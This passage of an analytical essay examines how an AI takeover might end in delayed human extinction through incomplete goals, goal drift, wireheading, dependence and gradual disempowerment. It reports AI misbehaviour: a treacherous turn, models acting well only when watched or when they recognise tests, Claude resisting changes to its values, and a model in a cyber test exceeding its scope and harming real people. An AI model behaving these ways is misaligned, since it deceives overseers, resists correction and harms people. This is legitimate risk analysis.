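Growiec and Prettner calculated that a benevolent planner would accept an ε of up to 0.00087 in exchange for the growth from transformative AI, rather than do without it. This assumes 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and a planner for whom extra consumption loses its value fairly slowly. The figure is not an estimate of the actual risk, which could be far higher or lower.

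As a rough guess, ε is 0.00043 if today's hazard is 0.1% a year and people consume about ten times what they need to survive. At 30% growth, people could then expect to last about 100 years after a takeover. But Stern's 0.1% is itself a guess, and nobody has shown that the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. Because the expected lifespan depends on the square root of ε, an error in ε by a factor of 100 changes the lifespan by only a factor of ten.

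The choice of formula for the hazard may matter more. Growiec and Prettner also try one in which the hazard approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. With a ceiling of 0.1% a year, humanity would last more than 1,000 years on average, however fast the economy grew.

Thorstad questions whether consumption should be in the formula. As Harris explains, he calls the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's high risk is temporary, but thinks the most worrying risks come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials, and consuming more goods, such as cars, doesn't improve that ability. He also doubts that more work on safety would always reduce risk, or that real societies would choose the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since changed their model so that the hazard rises with the level of technology,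 and they believe it now withstands his criticism of the earlier draft.

If Thorstad is right about technology, a takeover could reduce some of the worst risks even while the economy grew explosively. The AI could invent technologies without letting people use them, and terrorists can't make a pathogen without a laboratory. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 post about Aschenbrenner's first draft, suggests another reason by arguing that countries will build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, no matter how rich they are. A single AI in control of the world would end that fear, though several competing AIs might not.

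New technology could still be dangerous under the AI's control. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of having a technology from the risk of developing it. They compare development to drawing balls from an urn, some of which might destroy civilisation, an image they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose there are 500 risky experiments left, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The total chance of extinction is 39%, whether the AI does five experiments a year or fifty. But people would face the danger for a century at five a year and for only a decade at fifty, so a faster AI would bring any extinction forward.

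Stopping all development wouldn't make people safe if dangerous technologies already existed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high, partly because new technology can make old technology safer. In the version of Growiec and Prettner's model without safety spending, growth can only raise the hazard. That is too pessimistic if some of the AI's inventions happen to protect people as well as machines.

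It is also too pessimistic about disasters that would hurt the AI. An AI that spent nothing on human safety would still try to prevent wars and accidents that could destroy its factories, and people nearby would benefit. It would have much less reason to clear the air of a poison that did not harm machines. If people died out under such an AI, pollution or disease would therefore be a more likely cause than nuclear war.

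## Human dependence on the AI and slow loss of resilience

An AI that protected people from wars, epidemics and asteroids could still endanger them by making them dependent on it. If it grew their food, ran their power grid and treated their illnesses for long enough, they might lose the ability to do these things themselves. They could then die if the AI stopped working or no longer served them. The AI might still need human workers just after a takeover, but a century later the dependence might be mostly on the human side.

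### Losing the skills and tools to live without the AI

People would begin to lose skills before the AI had taken over every job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, students have less reason to train for it and firms have less reason to teach it. Firms invest in AI instead, which speeds up the automation they expected. Kulveit and colleagues infer this from people's incentives and don't measure it.

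Within a lifetime, there might be no one left who remembers how to do the work the AI took over. An engineer who was 30 when it took over the last power station would be 80 after 50 years. Growiec and Prettner also expect an AI to replace today's equipment with robotic factories and specialised computers that people couldn't operate without it. Even someone who had kept up the old skills might have no machines to use them on.

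People can die for lack of practical knowledge even when they are strong and well equipped. In a 2020 study of whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, Luisa Rodriguez gives several examples from Joseph Henrich's work. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition got stuck in the Arctic and slowly died because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. European explorers in Australia and Florida died in places with plenty of food because they didn't know how to find or prepare it.

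An AI that cared about people could prevent much of this by paying some of them to keep farming with simple tools. It would have to value their farming as insurance, since its own farms would produce more food for less effort.

The AI's goals could also affect how many people there were. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI that maximised only average wellbeing would prefer a small population, and might reduce human numbers through birth control or killing. If the AI then stopped working, a population of a hundred thousand would be much closer to extinction than one of eight billion. If people instead chose to have fewer children, the population would take far longer to fall that low. With each generation three quarters the size of the last, the fall from eight billion to a hundred thousand would take about 40 generations, or more than a thousand years.

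### Failure mode 5: the AI stops working

In Growiec and Prettner's fifth failure mode, the AI that runs a fully automated world eventually stops working. One possible reason is "wireheading", in which an AI changes itself to get the highest possible reward without earning it. Suppose an AI is scored on how well people live, and discovers how to write the maximum score into its own memory. It then no longer needs to run farms or hospitals to get a high score. The AI might also switch itself off because it expects the future to be worse than nothing by its own standards.

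Neither explanation is fully convincing. An AI that wanted people to live well would foresee that tampering with its score would leave them hungry, so it would have a reason not to tamper. This follows from Growiec and Prettner's view that an AI will normally protect its goals from change. Such wireheading is more likely if training produces an AI that values the score itself. But that AI would still need electricity to keep its score high, so it might run and defend its power plants while ignoring people, who could then be worse off than with no AI at all.

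A deliberate switch-off is also hard to explain if the AI's goals are close to human ones. In the utility function that Growiec and Prettner use for their calculations, life has positive value whenever people consume more than they need to survive. An AI that maximised this function would have no reason to switch off while consumption stayed above that level. It might do so if it gave more weight to suffering, or valued something besides human consumption.

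The two economists also allow for the AI breaking down for another reason, such as a software fault. A capable AI would presumably keep spare copies of itself in many places, but these would help only if they didn't share the fault. Suppose ten AIs each run a tenth of the world, and each has a 1% chance of breaking down each year. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all ten break down in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If the fault is in software they all run, the chance could be as high as 1%.

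A shared fault is more plausible if a single AI runs everything, as Growiec and Prettner assume. The AI could protect itself by testing changes on a few copies first, or by keeping an older version on standby. A superintelligence would probably think of this. So regional breakdowns that the rest of the system could repair seem more likely than a worldwide one.

If the AI stopped everywhere, the consequences would depend heavily on when. In the first few years, people would still have most of their skills and machines. Growiec and Prettner don't count an AI that wireheads immediately as having taken over. After a century, people might have to rebuild from a primitive level of technology in the middle of violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner say this may or may not be an existential threat, and don't estimate the chance of extinction. On a survival curve, M(t) would stay at 1 until the AI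 stopped, then fall by the probability that nobody survived.

### Recovery after a collapse

Rodriguez's study covers much of what would happen next, although it isn't about AI. Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, for more than six months. Survivors would at first live on what was left in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez expects that after initial fighting over these supplies, they would keep a smaller number of people alive for one to ten years. During this "grace period", survivors could learn to farm, fish and purify water.

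The table gives Rodriguez's judgements of how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation.

| Killed in the initial catastrophe | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
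| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

These judgements are optimistic partly because survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same risk per group, the chance that all of them die out rises to 45%. Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be at so much risk.

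The genetic minimum is far smaller. An article on endangered species in The Conversation describes a "50/500 rule", under which a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding and at least 500 to keep its ability to adapt. Effective size is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals, because some have no young and others have many. A population of effective size N loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic diversity each generation, which is 1% at 50 and 0.1% at 500.

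Rodriguez puts the minimum viable human population at 100 to 1,000 people, and adds that even a smaller group wouldn't necessarily die out. Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and now number ten million despite higher rates of several inherited diseases. Extinction becomes likely at populations well above this genetic minimum, because droughts, disease and failed harvests could kill a few thousand people before inbreeding did much harm.

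Several reasons for optimism might no longer apply after a century of AI rule. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and that more than 50 million of them could probably still feed themselves after a collapse. If the AI had fed everyone for generations, there might be no such farmers left. The grace period would also be shorter if the AI delivered food every day and people kept little at home.

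The surviving groups might also be more likely to die out together. If there were a 20% chance that nobody could grow food without the AI, the chance of extinction would be at least 20%, however many groups there were. Groups that all planted the same AI-designed crop could lose it to the same disease.

The state of the planet would matter even more. If the AI had left Earth's climate and soil intact, a few million unskilled people would have a reasonable chance of working out how to farm. If its industry had made the surface uninhabitable and people lived in a sealed shelter, they might survive only as long as the air and water lasted. An AI that kept people alive using as few resources as possible would therefore leave them very little chance of surviving without it.

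All of these estimates are rough. *Civilisation resilience*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is also optimistic about survival but warns that very little research has been done and the optimism could be mistaken. Rodriguez leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe or of centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. People who survived the loss of the AI would still face both risks.

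### Decisive and accumulative risk

People might not notice how fragile their situation had become until something went wrong. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how AI could cause an existential catastrophe in this way, a category that includes extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. The paper calls this an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken connected systems until some trigger causes a collapse from which society can't recover. A "decisive" risk, by contrast, is the risk of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources.

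Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts, and criminals can use household devices to attack power grids.

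The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots break out. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust them or each other. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Any one of these problems might have been manageable if the others hadn't weakened the response.

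No AI takes over in this scenario. Many separate AI systems contribute to the damage, often as tools of companies, governments and criminals, and Kasirzadeh doesn't say who launches the final attack. The scenario ends with a danger of irreversible collapse and doesn't describe extinction. If everyone did die, AI would have caused the extinction without first taking over.

An AI takeover could come before or after these risks build up. Governments that had lost public trust would be easier for an AI to overrule, so the damage might help it take power. The same process could also continue under AI rule. People's own farms, clinics and power plants might fall out of use one by one, with no visible harm until the AI stopped and people needed all of them at once.

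Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because Rodriguez's scattered survivors don't need international trade to grow food. To be permanent, the collapse would also have to damage the climate, the soil or people's basic knowledge.

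A system can also lose resilience without any warning signs. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. For decades, deregulation let banks hold less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock could bring down the whole system, although no single bank controlled it.

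Central banks run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a financial shock. People who relied on an AI could run a similar test by switching it off in one region for a month and seeing what failed. After a takeover, they could do this only if the AI let them.

### Gradual disempowerment

An AI economy could also fail people without malfunctioning. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today largely because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and roughly 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they can work. If AI does the work, wages no longer link production to human needs.

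Competition between companies would make this hard to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues call the less severe outcome relative disempowerment. People might still be rich from investments or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they couldn't reliably meet their basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains they depend on. Entertainment could still be cheap, since it would need little besides computing power.

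*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford what they need to survive.

States could help by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens have some power over states because states need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. A government that lived on AI revenue and had automated its police and army might not need its citizens at all. Redistribution would then make people dependent on a state that no longer had much reason to look after them.

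Their argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that killed off its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could keep going could survive even if it destroyed the people who believed in it.

None of this requires an AI to plan a takeover, or even to have the wrong goals. Each system might do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost control. The result could still meet Growiec and Prettner's definition of a takeover, but not Greenblatt's. It would also be hard to say when the takeover happened. If people lost control sometime between 2040 and 2070 and died out in 2072, their extinction would be immediate counting from 2070 but delayed counting from 2040.

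### Whether the erosion would end in extinction

Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that people would lose power permanently. They say this "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because people need substantial resources to flourish and might eventually be unable to feed or protect themselves. They give no date or probability for extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, puts a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI and dying out from pollution, resource depletion or war. In most of these cases, he expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

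The erosion could stop at a loss of relative power, because a fast-growing economy can make people richer even as their share of it shrinks. Suppose the economy doubles every three years, or grows about tenfold a decade, while the human share of income halves every decade. People's total income would still grow about fivefold a decade, and they could buy far more of anything factories can produce.

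Land is different because its supply is limited. If its price rose as fast as the economy, the amount people could afford would halve every decade, falling to about a thousandth of the original amount after a century. People who already owned farmland could keep it, but only while the state protected their property. Whether disempowerment leads to extinction therefore depends less on average income than on whether people keep their claim to enough land, water and energy to live.

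People might fight for that claim before losing it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh as well as Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as passive. Their accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse, but real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance as more people lose their jobs, especially since many will be skilled professionals who know how to organise.

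Resistance may not be enough. Jedlička acknowledges that early machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and doesn't rule out a takeover or a permanent loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could help a state predict protests and stop them before they grow. Resistance would therefore be most useful early on, while employers still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers.

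Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, because their laws and institutions differ. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the US. Some regions might therefore keep human farmers and doctors long after others stopped training them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries limiting AI would fall behind economically, but even a poor region could preserve the skills humanity would need if the AI stopped.

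A few isolated communities could do the same if the AI left them alone. By Rodriguez's figures, a single community of 1,000 people could be large enough to avoid dying out from inbreeding, though it would take many such communities to make survival likely. Their independence would help them much less if the AI economy kept running and had a use for their land.

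## New capabilities or knowledge that turn a tolerable AI lethal

An AI that had looked after people for decades could kill them without malfunctioning or changing its goals. Its actions also depend on its options, so a new option can be enough. A new option had a similar effect on people in nineteenth-century Asia. Many families lived mostly on rice, and pounding it by hand left some of the bran on the grain. Steam-powered mills then made it cheap to remove all the bran. People had always liked white rice, so they ate more of it, and many died of beriberi, a disease that can cause heart failure. The bran had contained vitamin B1, which nobody had discovered yet, and doctors needed decades to trace the disease to the milling.

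Growiec and Prettner describe two ways in which an AI could make this kind of mistake on a larger scale. In failure mode 2, the AI's goal leaves out something people need, and in failure mode 3, it includes something that kills them. Either AI may do no harm for a long time because it lacks the technology or wealth to act on the flaw.

### An AI that values food but not air

In failure mode 2, human consumption has two parts, C₁ and C₂, and people need both. The AI values only C₁, so it maximises

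∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C₁(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C₁ − C₂ − δK

The other symbols mean the same as in failure mode 1. C₂ uses up output and does not advance the AI's objective, so the AI cuts it to the lowest level it can, usually zero. Growiec and Prettner suggest that C₂ might be fresh water, a particular nutrient, oxygen or a survivable air temperature.

If the AI can cut C₂ right away, people die then. If it can't yet make C₁ without C₂, they survive until a new technology separates the two at t_tech, so ET = t_tech. The technology doesn't have to eliminate C₂, because people die as soon as C₂ falls below what they need to survive.

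Suppose people live in a sealed habitat where an AI grows crops that supply both food and oxygen. The AI has 100 units of resources a year. Every two units produce one unit of food and one of oxygen, and people need at least 20 units of each. The AI's goal is only to produce food, so it uses all its resources on crops. This gives people 50 units each of food and oxygen, more than they need.

The AI then invents a vat that uses one unit of resources to make one unit of food from chemicals, and releases no oxygen. The table shows the AI's choices.

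| What the AI runs | Food | Air | Value to the AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 50 | 50 | 50 | Alive |
| Vats only | 100 | 0 | 100 | Dead |
| Enough crops for 20 units of air, and vats | 80 | 20 | 80 | Alive |

The AI closes the farms because the vats double its food output. It could keep everyone alive by giving up a fifth of that food, but its goal gives it no reason to. A slight preference for keeping people alive might not be enough to make it give up that much, though it could be enough for an AI with far more resources.

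The AI becomes lethal when making food in vats takes fewer resources than growing crops, which may be later than when the vats are invented. If a unit of vat food took three units of resources at first, the AI could make only 33 units that way and would stick with farming. If the amount needed then fell by 10% a year, the AI would switch after about four years.

Growiec and Prettner treat t_tech as given, but an AI that expected the vats to produce much more food would have a good reason to develop them. People might even welcome the research. It would bring their deaths closer even if the AI never looked for a way to kill anyone.

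The date of extinction also depends on how many human needs the AI's goal leaves out. If the invention that separates air from food has a 2% chance of arriving each year, people would survive for 50 years on average. If the goal omits five needs, each with its own 2% chance per year of becoming separable, average survival would fall to about ten years, because the first of the five inventions to arrive is enough to kill everyone.

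All of this assumes that the AI values food whether or not anyone is alive to eat it, as in the equation. An AI whose goal counted only meals eaten by people would have to keep the air breathable.

### Why incomplete goals tend to do harm eventually

Failure mode 2 is based on a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the paper's model, a human cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot an objective that includes fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature leaves less room for the others. The robot changes the world step by step, and its objective eventually gets as high as the limits allow.

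If the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these features a little and use the freed resources to improve something in the objective. This may be harmless if the lowest possible value is tolerable.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Choose any level of human welfare, however low. A robot with an incomplete objective will eventually push welfare down to that level or below if two conditions hold:

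- The set of possible states in which welfare stays above any given level is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the human.
- At least one feature missing from the objective can fall low enough.

Without compactness, there is at least one incomplete objective that the robot could pursue forever while welfare kept returning to an acceptable level. Compactness is a fairly natural condition because it holds, with some technical assumptions, if each extra unit of a feature matters less to the human, relative to the resources it takes up, than the unit before.

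Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The algorithm's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total welfare of 16. The algorithm shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement. Total welfare first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, so anyone judging the algorithm halfway through would call it a success. Welfare then falls to about 14 by the time diversity and wellbeing reach zero.

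The theorem doesn't specify when the harm occurs. It also assumes that having less of one feature always frees resources for another, which isn't true in the habitat until the AI invents the vats. Before then, cutting the air supply would only mean growing fewer crops. The vats make the assumption true, so the theorem then applies. Growiec and Prettner get a delayed extinction by supposing that one of the theorem's assumptions is false at first.

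### A lethal luxury

The AI in failure mode 3 cares about everything people need, but also values some good C† that kills them. Growiec and Prettner suggest a self-replicating nanobot, a virus, or an addictive drug that nobody had come across when the AI's values were fixed. People may die immediately or later, in which case their expected lifespan is the time until then. Death might be delayed, for example, because C† is a luxury that the AI produces only once it is rich.

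For example, suppose the AI values log C + log(C† + 1,000), where C is human consumption, and divides each year's output between the two goods. An extra unit of C is worth 1/C to the AI, and the first unit of C† is worth 1/1,000. While output is below 1,000, the AI does best by giving all of it to people. Above 1,000, the AI starts to make C†. If output is 1 at the takeover, it reaches 1,000 in year 23 at 30% annual growth, or in year 345 at 2%.

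People would get richer every year until then, and nothing the AI produced would reveal its interest in C†. If C† were a virus, the first unit might be enough to kill everyone, while a drug would probably take longer.

An AI's goal could come to include something harmful if training rewarded a useful step as though it were the aim. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight error of this kind can have severe effects. Suppose an agent earns 100 points each time it reaches its real goal, but a full round takes 1,000 steps because it must wait a long time before trying again. It then averages 0.1 points per step. If its designers also give it 5 points for each step it spends at a useful halfway point, it earns 50 times as much by staying there and never reaching the goal.

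An AI that was slightly rewarded in training for acquiring computing power might end up pursuing little else. This would not harm people while land and energy were plentiful, but it might kill them once the AI needed their farmland for data centres.

### When the goal itself changes

An AI's goals might also change after the takeover, if an updated version or a more powerful successor interpreted them differently. Growiec and Prettner think the goals might become too narrow, too wide or unrelated to human needs, any of which could kill people even if the original AI would have protected them.

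This risk depends more on the number of versions than on the number of years. If each new version has a 1% chance of losing the original goal, the chance that at least one of the next hundred does is 63%. A hundred versions would take a century at one a year, but about two years at one a week.

However, an AI that wanted to keep its goals would have as much reason as people do to worry about this. It could test each successor carefully, or refuse to build one until it knew how to pass on its goals. Errors are therefore most likely if the AI is racing others or doesn't notice that anything has changed.

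People who train AI models often fail to foresee such changes. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training by training it further on harmless data. Later researchers found "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice or unpopular tastes in art, can make a model misbehave in many others. An AI far more capable than today's researchers might make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it would be changing a much more complicated system.

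A discovery about the world could change an AI's goal without anyone modifying its software. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an "ontological crisis", where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. Suppose an AI knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, so its goal would no longer be clearly defined. It would have to translate the goal into the new model before it could plan anything.

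De Blanc tested a way to do this on a very simple case. An agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program looks for the translation between the two models that lets each predict the other as well as possible. In its best result from ten runs, the right-hand end of the old corridor corresponded to that of the new one, so the agent would go where a person would expect.

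The program also got stuck on several worse translations. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. An AI could avoid the problem by pursuing a reward signal that stays well defined whatever it learns about physics. But it might then wirehead, manipulating the signal instead of improving the world.

An ontological crisis could be lethal if it changed what an AI counts as a person. Suppose an AI's goal is to keep every person alive, and it concludes from neuroscience that a person is the information stored in a brain. It might then scan everyone's brain, store the scans safely and stop producing food. *Homo sapiens* would starve to extinction, even though the AI would have kept everyone alive by its own standards.

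### An AI that was hostile all along

Nick Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise stop it, and turns on them once it is strong enough. Its behaviour changes suddenly, but its goals were always dangerous. The AI in the race ending of AI 2027 behaves like this.

The AI in the habitat doesn't deceive anyone. Before it invented the vats, it could have truthfully said that it wanted to grow as much food as possible, and it might not have known that it would ever be able to grow food without air.

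A treacherous turn is a good explanation for a delay that begins before the takeover and lasts until the AI can do without human workers, but it explains a longer delay less well. After a takeover people can't overrule the AI, and once robots do all the work it has nothing to gain by hiding its intentions. If people died out after living safely under such an AI for a century, the cause would more likely be a new invention or a change in its goals than a plan it had hidden all that time.

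### What people might notice beforehand

In all these cases the AI could behave well until shortly before people died. The table shows what might still reveal the danger.

| Cause of death | When the AI behaves well | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gains a new option | While it lacks the option | It makes a lethal choice in a simulation that includes the option |
| The AI's goal changes | Until the change | Old and new versions choose differently in the same situation |
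| A treacherous turn | While people could still stop it | It misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching, or its internal workings reveal a plan |

People in the habitat could simulate the vats to see what the AI would do, but this would work only for inventions they had thought of. Without the simulation, they would probably have no warning, because while crops supply both food and air, the air stays good until the farms close. If the AI were able to cut the air supply gradually, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people might feel short of breath in time to complain.

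Observing the AI for longer wouldn't reveal its goal either, because an AI that values only food acts exactly like one that values both food and air as long as the two come together. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the AI may end up with the wrong one, and the difference shows only in a new situation.

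Simulations are much less reliable against a treacherous AI, because it might recognise the test and choose the crops. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. A deceptive model might behave well only when it is observed, but a model can also behave badly in a new situation without being deceptive. A surprise test that would reveal an honest AI's flaw may therefore only alert a dishonest AI to the test.

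### Corrigible AI and locked-in values

A corrigible AI would let people add air to its goal, either before the vats existed, when the change would not reduce food output, or afterwards, when it would cut output from 100 to 80. An AI with locked-in values would resist the change because, judged by its existing goal, that drop is a loss of 20. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues observed this kind of resistance in Anthropic's Claude.

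A corrigible AI would also accept repairs after a faulty update, unless the update had damaged its willingness to accept them. In an ontological crisis, it could ask people what they meant by "alive" before it closed the farms. But it would need to tell good corrections from bad ones. Growiec and Prettner want an AI whose goals can adapt to new information but can't be changed in deadly ways, and nobody knows how to build one reliably.

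Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show mathematically how correction can help. In one version of their model, people check on a robot at regular intervals and either give it a new objective or switch it off. If the robot might ruin something valuable for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes resources, people can do better by telling it to work on whatever they currently care about most and revising the objective before it goes too far. As long as the robot works slowly enough compared with the checks, welfare is certain to improve until the things people care about most all matter equally.

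This condition on speed would matter in the habitat. If people reviewed the AI's goal once a year and the air lasted only a month after the farms closed, everyone would be dead before the next review, even though the AI would have accepted a correction. A corrigible AI would therefore also have to ask before making big changes, or learn what people need quickly enough to correct itself. Slower causes of death, such as a missing vitamin, would leave more time for a correction.

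Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps everything outside its objective unchanged, so any progress it makes on that objective benefits people. An AI that followed this rule would keep the air breathable even without knowing why that mattered. But it would have to leave an enormous number of things unchanged, and an AI whose industry doubled every year or two could hardly avoid changing some of them.

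Locked-in values offer no such protection, because an AI that locks in an incomplete goal also locks in its omissions. Locking might prevent deliberate tampering but not an error the AI doesn't notice, and the new version would then defend its altered goal just as firmly. Locking in a goal's wording also wouldn't settle what the words mean after an ontological crisis. The AI would have to choose an interpretation, and people couldn't change it if the AI chose badly.

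An AI that plans a treacherous turn is only pretending to accept correction, so corrigibility would help only if people made the AI genuinely corrigible before it took over.

### Whether a capable AI would know better

An AI clever enough to run the world can understand that people need air without caring whether they get it. The AI in the habitat could predict to the hour when the last person would suffocate and still close the farms, because its goal gives no weight to deaths. Growiec and Prettner appeal here to Bostrom's orthogonality principle, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

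Understanding would help an AI whose goal was to give people whatever they need, rather than a fixed list of goods. It would treat every discovery about human biology as a reason to act differently. Today's language models are arguably closer to this than to the AI in the habitat. They learn from human writing and usually try to work out what a person means, so nobody has to specify that people need oxygen.

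This makes the oxygen example less likely, but the flaw could still concern a need that people haven't discovered yet. Nobody in 1870 could have told an AI to preserve vitamin B1. An AI that cared about people would keep looking for such needs, but might not find them all in time.

A recent incident shows that a model can describe an action as harmful and still take it. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

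The UK AI Security Institute then replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their improvement might come from better goals or from recognising the test.

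### Evidence from current systems

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the best-known experiments on goals that go wrong in new situations. They trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

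Newer work tries to predict such failures. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers AIs from more than 100 training processes, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Companies train modern AI in several stages, and according to the paper, researchers know comparatively little about how these stages combine to shape its behaviour in new situations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* also says the field has "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalise. If researchers can't yet predict how models will generalise even when they can test them thousands of times, they have little basis for predicting what an AI would do with inventions that don't exist yet.

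In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

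A model that is safe mainly because of what it can't do is in a similar position to the AI in the habitat before it invented the vats. Its goals may be fine, but its good record doesn't show that they are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models get bigger.

Limited capabilities may not be reassuring for much longer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

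In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about the future.

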